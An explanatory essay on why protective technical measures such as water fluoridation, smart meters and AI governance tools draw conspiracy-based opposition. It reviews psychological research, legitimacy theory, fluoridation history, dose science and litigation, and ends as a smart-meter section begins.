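# Why technical safety measures become targets of conspiracy opposition

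## What conspiracy opposition is, and when people accept a protective measure

Governments, utilities and companies run many technical measures that protect the public or maintain shared resources, such as a water supply or a power grid. Most attract little attention, but some people come to see a few of them as a cover for poisoning, watching or controlling the public. In January 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. *Don't Drink That Water!* (2014), an essay on the rhetoric of the fluoridation dispute, recounts that opponents have since called the practice a deliberate attack on public health, and that some claim a precedent in Nazi concentration camps. Smart electricity meters, 5G masts and COVID-19 contact-tracing apps later drew similar suspicions. Measures for governing artificial intelligence could draw them too. These measures include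 compute monitoring (tracking who holds large amounts of AI computing power, where it is, or what they use it for), AI audits (examinations of an AI system or its developer, against stated criteria, by someone other than the team that built it) and content provenance (information about how a picture, recording or text was made and later edited).

A conspiracy theory explains events as a secret plot by powerful people, and its holders lack adequate evidence for it. Psychologists usually leave the lack of evidence out of their definitions. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, define conspiracy theories as explanations of important events as secret plots by powerful and malevolent groups. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, write of collusion that is "not (yet) public knowledge", where "yet" implies that some suspicions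 turn out to be true. A questionnaire based on a definition that omits evidence therefore counts well-founded suspicions together with unfounded ones.

Conspiracy opposition is resistance to a measure on the grounds that its stated purpose hides a secret, harmful one. Ordinary objections concern cost, risk, privacy, consent or effectiveness and do not assume a plot. A resident makes an ordinary objection if she says that the council had no right to medicate her through the water supply without asking, or if she doubts that the dose is safe for infants. She moves to conspiracy opposition if she says that the council knows the water is harmful and takes money to hide it. Fear of function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one, is a borderline case. It does not require a plot, since officials can set up a database in good faith and their successors can find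 another use for it. It becomes conspiracy opposition when someone claims that the second use was the secret aim all along.

Real campaigns seldom keep ordinary objections separate from conspiracy claims. *Don't Drink That Water!* quotes at length an undated anti-fluoride text, which begins with the point that fluoride is a by-product of making aluminium, cement, steel, phosphates and nuclear arms, and that disposing of it is expensive. Anyone can check that, and *Don't Drink That Water!* does not dispute that water utilities buy an industrial by-product. The text then uses a "what if" to suggest that lobbyists might have bought the studies, the media coverage and lucrative posts inside the American Dental Association. Next it turns to the money that companies make by selling what they would otherwise pay to throw away. Taken alone, this is an ordinary objection about conflict of interest,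 and a fair reason to ask who funded the safety research. By this point, however, the text treats its supposition as fact and says the new profits leave "plenty to go around" for everyone involved. It offers no evidence that anyone was bought, but a reader who has accepted the points about the by-product and the profits may not notice the shift from supposition to fact.

The essay answers that manufacturing fluoride specially for drinking water would cost towns far more, and that a plot would require some 95 health organisations that endorse fluoridation to be colluding with big business. Both points are evidence against a plot, but they don't answer the question about research funding. The essay also classes fears of overdose and unease about fluoride's use in insecticides as conspiracy arguments, although neither worry presupposes a secret. An official who did the same would treat a question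 about an infant's dose as a conspiracy theory.

### A say, a fair procedure and good results

Legitimacy has two meanings. It can describe whether people in fact accept an authority's right to impose a measure, which shows up in polls, votes and compliance. It can also be a standard, meaning that there are good grounds for that acceptance. A measure can meet one definition without the other, since people may put up with a measure that nobody ever justified to them or reject one that has excellent reasons behind it.

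Political scientists divide the grounds for legitimacy into three types, which *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) sets out for the European Union. Two come from Fritz Scharpf. "Input" legitimacy comes from citizens having a say in decisions through debate, voting, and the ability to remove officials who ignore them. "Output" legitimacy comes from good results. People accept a government's coercive powers as long as they see those powers serving the common good within the community's norms. Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process between the vote and the result. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. These criteria rest on simpler expectations, such as that officials act legally and without bias.

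Schmidt argues that some of these grounds can make up for others. Good results and a strong say in the policy can each compensate for a lack of the other. Good procedure can't compensate for a lack of either, though bad procedure damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured what the Commission had achieved and gave its opponents an argument about democracy in general. More transparency doesn't always help either, since it can get in the way of efficacy or accountability.

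Schmidt wrote about the EU, but her account also fits water or electricity meters fairly well. She finds procedure indispensable above all in bureaucracies, where citizens may have only remote influence and results may be uncertain for some time. Most technical safety measures come from such bodies. Their results are also hard to notice, because success often means that something did not happen, such as a cavity that never formed. The lack of a public vote does not by itself make these measures illegitimate. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies delegate central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration, with good justification. But delegated measures lack the prior public consent that could help sustain them when people begin to doubt their results or the honesty of those who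 run them.

### Who believes conspiracy theories

Some people are more inclined than others to suspect a plot. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, call this general tendency conspiracy mentality and measure it with a short questionnaire that mentions no particular event. *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination* links it to weaker support among Americans for vaccinating children against COVID-19, and describes it as a predisposition to see those in power as a threat to the public.

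Douglas and colleagues group the psychological attractions of conspiracy theories under three motives: the epistemic wish to understand and be certain, the existential wish to feel safe and in control, and the social wish to think well of oneself and one's group. They doubt that conspiracy theories satisfy these wishes. In experiments, people who read conspiracy material felt less in control, were less inclined to vote, and trusted government institutions less, even institutions that the material had not mentioned. *Why Democracy Fuels Conspiracy Theories* (2022) treats such theories as more a symptom of distrust than a cause of democracy's troubles, but those experiments suggest that the theories also increase distrust.

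Biddlestone and colleagues pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found that the motives were only weakly correlated with conspiracy belief. The average correlation was .14 for epistemic motives and .16 for each of the other two. A correlation of .16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the differences in belief between people. In experiments, which are better evidence of cause, the effects were about half as large as in surveys, and results varied so much that a future study could well find a relationship in the opposite direction.

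Lacking control over one's own life has little association with belief in conspiracy theories, although psychologists long supposed that it led people to them. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) pooled the existing studies and found an overall effect of a twentieth of a standard deviation, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Biddlestone and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only .04 for low personal control. Political powerlessness and the belief that society is breaking down were much stronger predictors. A separate synthesis, CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, found that perceived discrimination was the strongest risk factor. So people who think the system is against them are more likely to be open to a theory about the water supply than people whose private lives are in disorder,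 and some of them may have good reason to think the system is against them.

Political defeat has a similar effect. Uscinski, Parent and Torres (2011), in *Conspiracy Theories are for Losers*, read letters to the editor of the *New York Times* from 1897 to 2010 and checked the pattern against letters in the *Chicago Tribune*. Both sides of American politics alleged conspiracies equally often overall, but each did so more when the other held the presidency. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 16 percent of the conspiracy letters accused the right when a Republican was president and 5 percent when a Democrat was, with roughly the reverse for accusations against the left. Editors chose which letters to print, so the counts reflect their preferences as well as the public's, but the survey evidence supports the same conclusion.

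The largest survey, *Conspiracy Mentality and Political Orientation across 26 countries* by Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues, gave the questionnaire to 104,253 people in two studies. Conspiracy mentality was higher at both political extremes than in the centre. The statistical model's term for this U shape was 0.062 in the first study and 0.220 in the second, both clearly above zero. A linear increase towards the right (0.115) was significant only in the first study. Countries varied considerably, with the right scoring higher in France, Poland and Sweden and the left scoring higher in Spain. Parties' economic positions made no difference once the team controlled for other factors, but voters of traditionalist, nationalist and authoritarian parties scored consistently higher.

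Imhoff and colleagues describe political orientation's contribution to conspiracy mentality as modest. Having little education or supporting a party outside government had a substantially larger association. The coefficient for supporters of governing parties was −0.42 in the first study and −0.64 in the second, and the difference between supporters of parties in and out of power appeared almost entirely on the right. Losing elections may make people suspicious, or suspicious people may choose parties that seldom win; a survey taken at one moment cannot show which. Winning does not always end the suspicion, since some parties continue to allege plots while in office. Newer studies do not change these findings much. *Political orientation, conspiracy mentality, and climate misinformation exposure and belief* (Santirocchi, Spataro and colleagues, 2026) links right-wing views to conspiracy mentality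 among 460 Italians, but results vary so much between countries that this is weak evidence about other places. *Free from conspiracies* reports that people who feel their society is free score somewhat lower, a difference that accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

### Imposed, invisible and unfamiliar risks

When the same population lives with two measures and only one becomes a target, differences between people cannot explain why. Part of the explanation is the kind of risk that a measure seems to bring. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure for activities that people choose, such as skiing and hunting, and for exposures they do not choose, such as those from electric power. He estimated that, for a similar benefit, the public accepts a risk about a thousand times greater when it is voluntary. The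 figure is rough because Starr counted only deaths, as a first step, and assumed that people found existing accident rates acceptable, when they may have had no alternative.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had volunteers rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as familiarity, controllability and the capacity to kill many people at once. Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). The ratings fell into two clusters. The first, which he called "dread", covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary or unfair in whom they hit. The second, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, cannot be observed or cause harm only after a delay. Lay people judged a risk to be greater and wanted stricter regulation mainly when the hazard scored higher on dread, whereas experts' judgements followed expected deaths much more closely. Lay people were weighing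 things that a count of deaths leaves out, including consent and fairness, and Slovic did not attribute their judgements to ignorance alone.

Fluoride in tap water has several of these qualities. Nobody can see it, its supposed harms would take years to appear, and avoiding it means buying other water. An opt-out, which is a right to refuse a measure that otherwise applies by default (with or without a fee), makes the exposure less imposed, but people still can't see it. Neither Starr nor Slovic showed that people who fear an imposed risk go on to infer a plot, but the connection is plausible. Someone who cannot observe an exposure has to rely on the agency that vouches for it, and a person who already distrusts that agency has nothing else to rely on.

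### The trouble with the label

The term "conspiracy theorist" can serve to dismiss a critic without answering the criticism. *Constructing unverifiable reality*, a study of a conspiracy community on YouTube, criticizes social scientists for often treating believers as pathological, and for strikingly inconsistent findings on who believes. *The contagiousness of memes* uses the term "conspiracy hypotheses" for legitimate counter-narratives that arise when the official story is uncertain, but acknowledges that the boundary between these and conspiracy theories is fluid. Questionnaires that measure conspiracy belief also have trouble drawing this boundary. For example, Imhoff and colleagues used the statement "government agencies closely monitor all citizens". In 2013, Edward Snowden's documents showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.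 After that, a well-informed person who was not inclined to believe in conspiracies might have rated the statement fairly high.

Some conspiracies are real, including some within agencies that protect the public. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, withholding treatment and deceiving them about it. Douglas and colleagues, who are critical of conspiracy thinking, write that elites "do conspire against public interests" and that conspiracy theories help to expose them.

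Not every suspicion deserves equal credit. People can examine each of a campaign's claims separately and ask what evidence supports it, how many people would have had to keep quiet, and what would count against it. The last question is often the most revealing because, as Douglas and colleagues point out, a conspiracy theory can dismiss any rebuttal by treating the person who offers it as one of the plotters. The charge about Tuskegee stood up to such questions because Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee, gave a journalist documents that other people could read. The anti-fluoride text has no comparable evidence that the dental association was bought, but it is correct that the fluoride comes from industrial waste streams.

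## Water fluoridation, from the first referendums to the bans of 2025

Dentists first knew fluoride as a cause of damage. In 1901 Frederick McKay, a dentist in Colorado Springs, began studying patients with brown, mottled teeth, a condition now called dental fluorosis. He later found similar defects in 80 percent of the town's schoolchildren. He suspected the drinking water, but chemists could find nothing unusual in it. An industrial laboratory found the cause in 1931, according to Distillations' *Pipe Dreams* (2011), a history of the American controversy. At a time when many people already distrusted aluminium, H. V. Churchill, chief chemist of the aluminium company Alcoa, tested the water of Bauxite, Arkansas, a company town where the children had stained teeth. He measured 13.2 milligrams of fluoride per litre, about 26 times the average.

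By 1928 McKay had also noticed that mottled teeth had markedly fewer cavities. H. Trendley Dean, a dental researcher at the US Public Health Service, compared towns across the country and tentatively concluded that 1 milligram of fluoride per litre of water protected children's teeth without causing much more fluorosis. Bacteria in the mouth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves minerals out of the enamel. Fluoride in the saliva helps those minerals return to the enamel in a form that resists acid better. Most of this happens on the surface of the tooth, so fluoride toothpaste works too, and later opponents could fairly ask what anyone gains by swallowing fluoride.

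Dean wanted long-term studies before anyone treated public supplies, and he persuaded his colleagues to run one. Grand Rapids would add fluoride for fifteen years while Muskegon, 40 miles away, went without. Newspapers wrongly announced that the trial would begin early in January 1945, and residents complained to city officials of sore gums and peeling enamel weeks before the city first added fluoride on 25 January. Tooth decay among the city's children then fell sooner than the researchers had expected, and Muskegon demanded fluoride too, which ended the comparison after six years. When the trial ended in 1959, examiners reported 55.5 percent fewer cavities per child. By then they had no untreated city to compare with, so the figure also reflects any other changes in diet and dental care since 1945.

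The Public Health Service and the American Dental Association both endorsed fluoridation in 1950, about a third of the way through the trial, under pressure from a Wisconsin committee led by John Frisch of the state dental society and Frank Bull of the state board of health. Opponents had some basis for calling the measure experimental, since the trial was still running.

### Two Wisconsin towns and a communist plot

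The first public defeat came in Frisch's own state. The council of Stevens Point rejected fluoridation in July 1949 but approved it that November. Alexander Y. Wallace, a local poet, collected enough signatures to force a referendum in September 1950. In May, the council secretly ordered fluoridation to begin. Wallace found out and told voters that outsiders were experimenting on the town. He printed handbills with a skull and crossbones and held rallies where supporters sang "Goodbye, Fluorine", but he also found experts who urged caution, much as Dean had. Residents rejected fluoridation by 3,705 votes to 2,166, or 63 percent. Nobody knows how many of them the secret order had turned against it, but Wallace was right that officials had acted behind the public's back.

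La Crosse's council took years to decide on fluoridation and began it in 1953, but voters overwhelmingly rejected it in 1954, according to the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire's *Distrust, Conspiracy, & Shifting Views on Public Health*. Readers of the *La Crosse Tribune* wrote that concentrated fluoride is harmful, that the rules forbade it in livestock feed, and that a mechanical failure could poison the whole town. Some residents doubted that a city had the legal power to add it. These were ordinary objections that people could check. An engineer could explain what would stop a faulty feeder from overdosing the supply, and a lawyer could look up the city's powers. The Citizens Group Against Fluoridation went much further, calling fluoride a "deadly poison" and a communist plot and asking parents whether they wanted their children to grow up "as slaves to Russia".

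The communist story first spread nationally in typewritten pamphlets passed from hand to hand. By the late 1950s more prominent right-wing groups had picked it up, in different versions. In 1960 a newspaper called *The Independent* wrote that former Communists had described fluoridation as a method of "Red Warfare", and it hinted that Communists had infiltrated the Public Health Service. Dan Smoot, whose newsletter had raised the subject a year earlier, did not blame Communists. He recalled the novel *Brave New World*, in which a government keeps its people docile with drugs, and argued that a government could use the water supply to do the same. In his account, "well-intentioned people" were laying the groundwork without understanding it. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, endorsed this warning about function creep.

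According to Distillations, most opponents saw fluoridation as government overreach and meant to fight it by democratic means, while a "small minority" saw a sinister plot. This is a historian's impression, not a count, but a later survey about a different plot gives some idea of scale. In 2013 the political scientists Eric Oliver and Thomas Wood asked a national sample of Americans whether fluoridation was a secret way for chemical companies to dump the by-products of phosphate mines, and 12 percent agreed. A group of that size can send many letters to newspapers, but it can't produce a 63 percent vote by itself.

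### Why so many towns voted no

Most doctors, dentists and professional associations supported fluoridation from the 1950s on, but voters rejected it in most referendums. Social scientists wrote dozens of studies trying to explain why. Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, reviews their explanations and objects to an assumption nearly all of them shared.

Opposition to fluoridation is hard to explain by misinformation alone, though that was the obvious explanation. An early study, by Mausner and Mausner in 1955, found that fewer opponents than supporters had finished high school. But the sociologist William Gamson and a colleague then found that people with the most and the least education both favoured fluoridation, while those in the middle were more opposed. Among towns, the best-educated had the most trouble adopting it. That does not prove that educated individuals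 voted no, since people in an educated town may simply be better at organising a campaign.

Gamson and others proposed instead that opponents were alienated: they felt powerless and poorly integrated into society, and opposing fluoridation gave them a chance to hit back at those who run things. The evidence came from campaign literature, interviews with campaign leaders and some small attitude surveys, but leaders are not typical of the people who vote with them. A more serious problem is that opinion changed too quickly. Polls taken before a local campaign often showed large majorities in favour in towns that then voted heavily against, and people do not become alienated from society during one campaign. Biddlestone and colleagues pooled much more recent research and did find a link between political powerlessness and belief in conspiracies. Alienation may therefore explain who wrote the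 "slaves to Russia" material better than it explains who voted no.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky explained the timing by what voters hear during a campaign. The American Dental Association takes one side and the American Academy of Nutrition takes the other. Most voters cannot tell which body has more authority, so they conclude that experts disagree and choose what looks like the safe option. Research on risk perception would predict this caution about an exposure that people cannot see or avoid. Yet Martin asks why campaigns against fluoride kept succeeding for decades when similar campaigns against pasteurised milk faded away.

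For a book published in 1969, Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal studied how political institutions were related to fluoridation decisions in more than 700 cities. Cities whose political structure gave residents little say, such as those with partisan elections for mayor and council, were the most likely to fluoridate, and stable blue-collar cities were especially receptive. Non-partisan systems gave residents more ways to take part and more often led to referendums, which fluoridation usually lost. The three concluded that broad popular participation "spells defeat to fluoridation". Their sample makes this the best-supported finding of the period, but it explains how cities adopted fluoridation, not why voters disliked it. Existing opposition may also account for some of the link, because a town is more likely to hold a referendum when many residents already object.

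Martin objects that almost all of these researchers assumed fluoridation was proven safe and effective, then looked for what was wrong with the people who doubted it. In 1977, for example, Arcus-Ting, Tessler and Wright asked people who had signed an anti-fluoridation petition in Massachusetts to agree or disagree with twelve statements, and concluded that the real opponents among them were misinformed. They marked it wrong to say that nobody had thoroughly tested fluoride's long-term effects, and right to say that fluoridation could reduce children's cavities by 50 to 60 percent. Reputable scientists disputed both judgments at the time. Both now look like poor tests of knowledge, since recent estimates of the benefit are far smaller and US government toxicologists were still reviewing fluoride's effects on the brain in 2024.

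He also argues that two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree. One may think that healthy teeth for every child outweigh a slight and doubtful risk, while the other thinks that nobody should have to run even a slight risk when parents who want fluoride can buy tablets. Measurement can't settle that disagreement, and a voter who takes the second view is neither ignorant nor alienated. Martin is less persuasive when he treats the charge of irrationality as merely a move in a social struggle. He grants that scientists' opinions do not all carry equal weight, but his approach offers little help in distinguishing a reasonable worry about compulsion, which is a value judgement, from the false claim that Moscow is behind fluoridation.

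Europe's experience complicates Sapolsky's conclusion that officials should decide on fluoridation instead of voters. Most European governments made the decision administratively, often at national level, and most of them declined fluoridation or abandoned it. The Danish environment minister cited unanswered questions about health and the environment. Martin goes too far in calling the European record a direct counter to all the American theories, because those theories were about how Americans voted. The record does show that experts and civil servants do not always choose fluoridation when they make the decision.

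British officials chose to fluoridate water without giving residents a formal way to object. After trials in Watford, Anglesey and Kilmarnock, the Ministry of Health told councils in December 1962 that it would approve local schemes, and Birmingham began in 1964. Between 1962 and 1967 councils and water boards made these decisions among themselves. A worried resident could write to a councillor or a newspaper, but no law required anyone to hold a hearing or reply. Catherine McColl, a Glasgow pensioner, later sued her regional council, and in 1983 Lord Jauncey ruled that she had not shown fluoridation to be harmful but that the council had no legal power to do it. La Crosse residents had questioned their own city's powers thirty years earlier, and the Scottish case showed that lawyers took such questions seriously. Parliament created the missing power in 1985, along with a duty to publicise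 proposals and consult local authorities.

### What fluoride does at today's doses

The present dispute is largely about dose, and a few concentrations recur in it.

| Fluoride in water (mg per litre) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Level that the US Public Health Service recommends |
| 1.0 | Dean's original target |
| 1.5 | World Health Organization guideline limit |
| 4.0 | Legal maximum in US public water |
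| 13.2 | Bauxite, Arkansas, in 1931 |

The benefit of fluoridation has shrunk since Grand Rapids. In 2024 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of fluoridation. In studies done after 1975, by which time fluoride toothpaste was common, starting fluoridation reduced decay by about a quarter of a baby tooth per child (0.24 teeth), with a range of uncertainty from no benefit to half a tooth. The estimate came from only two studies with 2,908 children, and Cochrane rated its certainty as low. An average of a quarter of a tooth per child can mean that one child in ten has two or three fewer decayed teeth while the rest gain nothing.

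The main document on possible harm is a review that the US National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, published in August 2024. It concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children, but found too little data to tell whether 0.7 milligrams has this effect. The worry began with researchers rather than campaigners. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*, which defends this research, notes that the National Research Council had already seen a possible risk to cognition in 2006, based on five epidemiological studies, and had called for more research. According to Science News' *Fluoride in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*, critics replied that much of the evidence came from places with far more fluoride than North American tap water usually contains, and that none came from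 the United States.

American data now exist, and the results are mixed. In August 2026 Katrina Simon of Columbia University and colleagues published a study of 2,514 children from 23 states in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. They matched the mothers' addresses during pregnancy to routine fluoride measurements of public water, and compared these with the children's cognitive test scores at ages 3 to 17. According to the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), where one of the senior authors works, fluoride levels below 0.675 milligrams per litre were not associated with lower scores. Above that level, each further half milligram was associated with a 3.36-point lower score for fluid cognition, which covers memory, attention and solving unfamiliar problems. The team found no such link for vocabulary.

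The threshold of 0.675 milligrams is just below the recommended 0.7, but the estimated effect at 0.7 is small. Based on the study's slope, a child whose mother drank water at 0.7 milligrams would score about a sixth of a point lower than a child at the threshold, on a scale where the average is 100. At 1.5 milligrams the difference would be about five and a half points. The threshold is uncertain because the researchers picked whichever value best fitted their data. Aegis Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning* reports that a smoother model of the same data became statistically significant only above 1.107 milligrams. The association also weakened when the team corrected for which families had ended up in the sample, most of them white and college-educated. It was six times as steep in children under 7 as in older ones, which could mean that schooling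 makes up for an early loss, or that the result is fragile. The researchers did not measure how much tap water the mothers drank. The paper is a reason to look more closely at water well above 0.7 milligrams, and the researchers ask regulators to reconsider the legal maximum of 4.

A smaller study found something similar at ordinary American exposures. Among 229 mothers and children in one US community, higher fluoride levels in pregnant women were associated with greater odds of behavioural problems in their children at age 3 (Pease, 2024, *Study explores association between fluoride exposure in pregnancy and neurobehavioral issues*). Such results can depend on how researchers measure exposure. The European Food Safety Authority's *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* mentions a study of 435 infants in which poorer eyesight at six months was associated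 with fluoride in the water but not with fluoride in the mothers' urine, a more direct measure of what they had absorbed.

The main evidence on the other side is *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course* (2025), by the demographer John Robert Warren, Rumore and colleagues. They used a nationally representative group of American high-school students and found no harm in adolescence or midlife from exposures typical of most places. *New study finds US fluoride exposure linked to better adolescent cognitive performance*, in ADA News, reports that the students who had grown up with fluoride did slightly better on tests. ADA News is published by the American Dental Association, which has campaigned for fluoridation since 1950. Warren's study measured school achievement instead of IQ, and the researchers had to assume that students had always lived where they went to school.

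Warren, Rumore and colleagues then tried to repair both weaknesses in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (2026). They studied 10,317 people who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957, using IQ scores from their school years and further tests up to the age of 80. They used census records to identify those who had stayed in the same county. Of 45 comparisons between people with and without fluoride, two were statistically significant, which is what chance would produce. The weak point is again exposure, because these people were born before any American city added fluoride. The group "exposed from birth" consists of those whose county had at least one well with enough natural fluoride. Many of them may have drunk other water, and errors of that sort tend to hide a real effect. The study is good evidence that fluoridation in childhood did not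 noticeably lower the IQ of a generation. It provides much less evidence about pregnancy, which Simon's team studied, so the two papers contradict each other less than their headlines do.

Kumar, Moss and colleagues, in *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling*, go further and write that the public "can be reassured". They found that studies of fluoride in pregnant women's urine had inconsistent results, and they list recent work from Sweden, China, Canada, Denmark and Australia that showed no deficit at low exposure. Inconsistent results are a reason to doubt a hazard but don't show that none exists, and they wrote before Simon's paper appeared. Another concern, that fluoridation affects birth weight, has less support. Krebs, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Community Water Fluoridation and Birth Outcomes*, compared nearly 11.5 million births in 677 US counties before and after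 fluoridation began and found no significant change in birth weight.

### The courts, the bans and the federal review

American opponents had a legal procedure for forcing officials to respond, which British residents in the 1960s had lacked. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets citizens ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical, and sue if it refuses. Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network, Moms Against Fluoridation and several individuals petitioned in 2016 and sued when the agency refused. In September 2024 District Judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an "unreasonable risk" to health. He ordered the EPA to act but let it choose how. He wrote that he was not concluding with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful. The EPA normally wants a tenfold margin between the dose that causes harm and the dose that people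 receive, and if harm begins anywhere near 1.5 milligrams per litre, a level of 0.7 is too high to leave that margin.

The Biden administration's EPA filed the appeal on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration left office (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*, 2026). The Trump administration continued it, even though its own health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was saying that fluoride could harm children's brains. These politics do not fit a simple story about a cover-up. On 21 May 2026, in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges threw out Chen's decision on procedural grounds. After the first trial, Chen had paused the case for a year and a half to wait for the National Toxicology Program's review and then held a second trial,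 although both sides had asked him to decide on the existing evidence. The judges held that he had in effect taken over the case from the parties. They sent it back for him to decide "based solely on the first trial record", along with the question of whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue at all.

The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the decision important but narrow, because the judges did not rule on whether 0.7 milligrams is a risk. Supporters of fluoridation are therefore wrong to cite the decision as proof of safety, and opponents are wrong to cite the 2024 ruling as if it still stood. Oddly, the decision means Chen must now decide without the most thorough official review of the subject.

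In August, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to give them until 19 October to seek its review, according to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which mentions that they had also asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify its instructions. Natural News' *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge* (2026) reports that consumer groups petitioned the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing on 12 November. Natural News is a website with a long record of medical conspiracy theories, so its claim needs confirmation from the court's docket. The date is also puzzling, because the usual 45 days for such a petition ran out in early July. It would make sense only if the court had extended the deadline or reopened the matter.

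State politicians moved faster than the judges. In March 2025 Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and it made fluoride tablets easier to get from pharmacists. Florida followed in May with a law that does not name fluoride but forbids water additives that have no water-quality purpose. Warren and colleagues write that supporters of ending fluoridation in parts of the country prominently cited a pooled analysis of IQ studies whose evidence mostly concerned doses far above those in American tap water. The usual argument was that government should not medicate people without their consent, which opponents have said since 1950. Neither law depends on belief in a conspiracy. But a statewide ban can also override local consent, as Utah's did in Salt Lake County, where voters had approved fluoridation in 2000.

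Federal agencies have reopened the question as well. In April 2025 the health department said it would reconvene an expert task force to make a new recommendation on fluoride, and the EPA announced a review of the health risks. The EPA has since published the protocol for its toxicity assessment, which Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* describes as a priority of EPA administrator Lee Zeldin. The review falls under the Safe Drinking Water Act, which governs the legal maximum of 4 milligrams per liter. A lower maximum would first affect places with a lot of natural fluoride. A town that adds fluoride to reach 0.7 milligrams per liter would have to stop only if the new limit fell below that level.

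### What calmed the opposition, and for how long

Ridicule discredited the theory that fluoridation was a communist plot, but it did not end opposition to fluoridation. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), General Jack Ripper starts a nuclear war because he believes the theory, and audiences already knew it well enough to laugh. Few people have repeated it seriously since. But only a small minority had believed it, and the ridicule did not address other people's concerns about dose or consent. Cities continued to hold referendums, and in 2000 fluoridation won in only 12 of the 26 American cities that voted on it, according to Distillations.

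Leaving the decision to councils and health boards spread fluoridation. Five million Americans drank fluoridated water in 1951 and 41 million in 1960, and by 2008 it reached 72 percent of people on public systems. Many cities saw little open dispute for decades, but this depended on officials' continued agreement rather than on residents' acceptance. Lake Delton, Wisconsin, stopped fluoridating in 2018 over the protests of local dentists, and legislators in Utah and Florida took a few months to end programmes that had run for years.

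In January 2011 the federal health department proposed lowering the dose to 0.7 milligrams per litre because fluorosis had become more common among children since 1980, and it adopted that figure in 2015. This was a sensible response to evidence, but opponents took the proposal as an admission that they had been right all along. They had been partly right about fluorosis, and officials would have had less to retract if they had claimed less certainty at the start. In 1952 Dean had assured a congressional committee that children would not have "objectionable" mottling at 1 milligram per litre, and the committee's lawyer had asked him who decides what is objectionable.

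Voters in Calgary, Canada, rejected fluoridation four times between 1957 and 1971, approved it in 1989 and confirmed it in 1998. In 2011 the city council stopped it without another vote, partly to avoid the cost of replacing worn equipment. Researchers then compared seven-year-olds there with those in Edmonton, a similar city that had kept fluoridation. By the 2018–19 school year, 65 percent of the Calgary children had decay in their baby teeth, against 55 percent in Edmonton. Kumar and colleagues note that children's IQ scores in Calgary had not improved after fluoridation stopped. In October 2021 the city held another public vote, and about 62 percent chose to bring fluoridation back. The city resumed it at the end of June 2025, a few weeks after Florida had banned it.

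Calgary's residents could see what had happened to their own children's teeth and compare it with a neighbouring city, whereas voters in Stevens Point had only rival experts and a council that had already started fluoridation without them. Nobody planned the Calgary case as an experiment, and a single city proves little about others. Some 38 percent of Calgary's voters still said no, and they can ask for another plebiscite.

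## Smart electricity meters in California and the Netherlands

Opponents of fluoridation object to what a utility sends into their homes. Smart electricity meters raised a similar worry because many of them transmit by radio, but they also send the utility a record of when the household uses power. A mechanical meter keeps a running total, which an employee reads about once a month, while a smart meter stores a separate figure for every hour or quarter of an hour. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main supplier in northern California, has a website that shows customers their own hourly electricity use up to the previous day. Utilities want such readings so that they can charge different prices at different times, find power cuts sooner and stop sending out meter readers.

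The table gives one weekday's readings for an invented household with an electric water heater.

| Hours | Use in each hour (kWh) | What an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 | 0.3 | Only the fridge and standby devices are on |
| 6 to 7 | 2.4 | Someone gets up and takes a hot shower |
| 7 to 8 | 0.9 | Breakfast |
| 8 to 17 | 0.3 | The house is empty |
| 17 to 18 | 1.1 | Someone comes home |
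| 18 to 19 | 2.8 | Dinner is in the oven |
| 19 to 22 | 0.8 | Lights and television |
| 22 to midnight | 0.3 | Bedtime |

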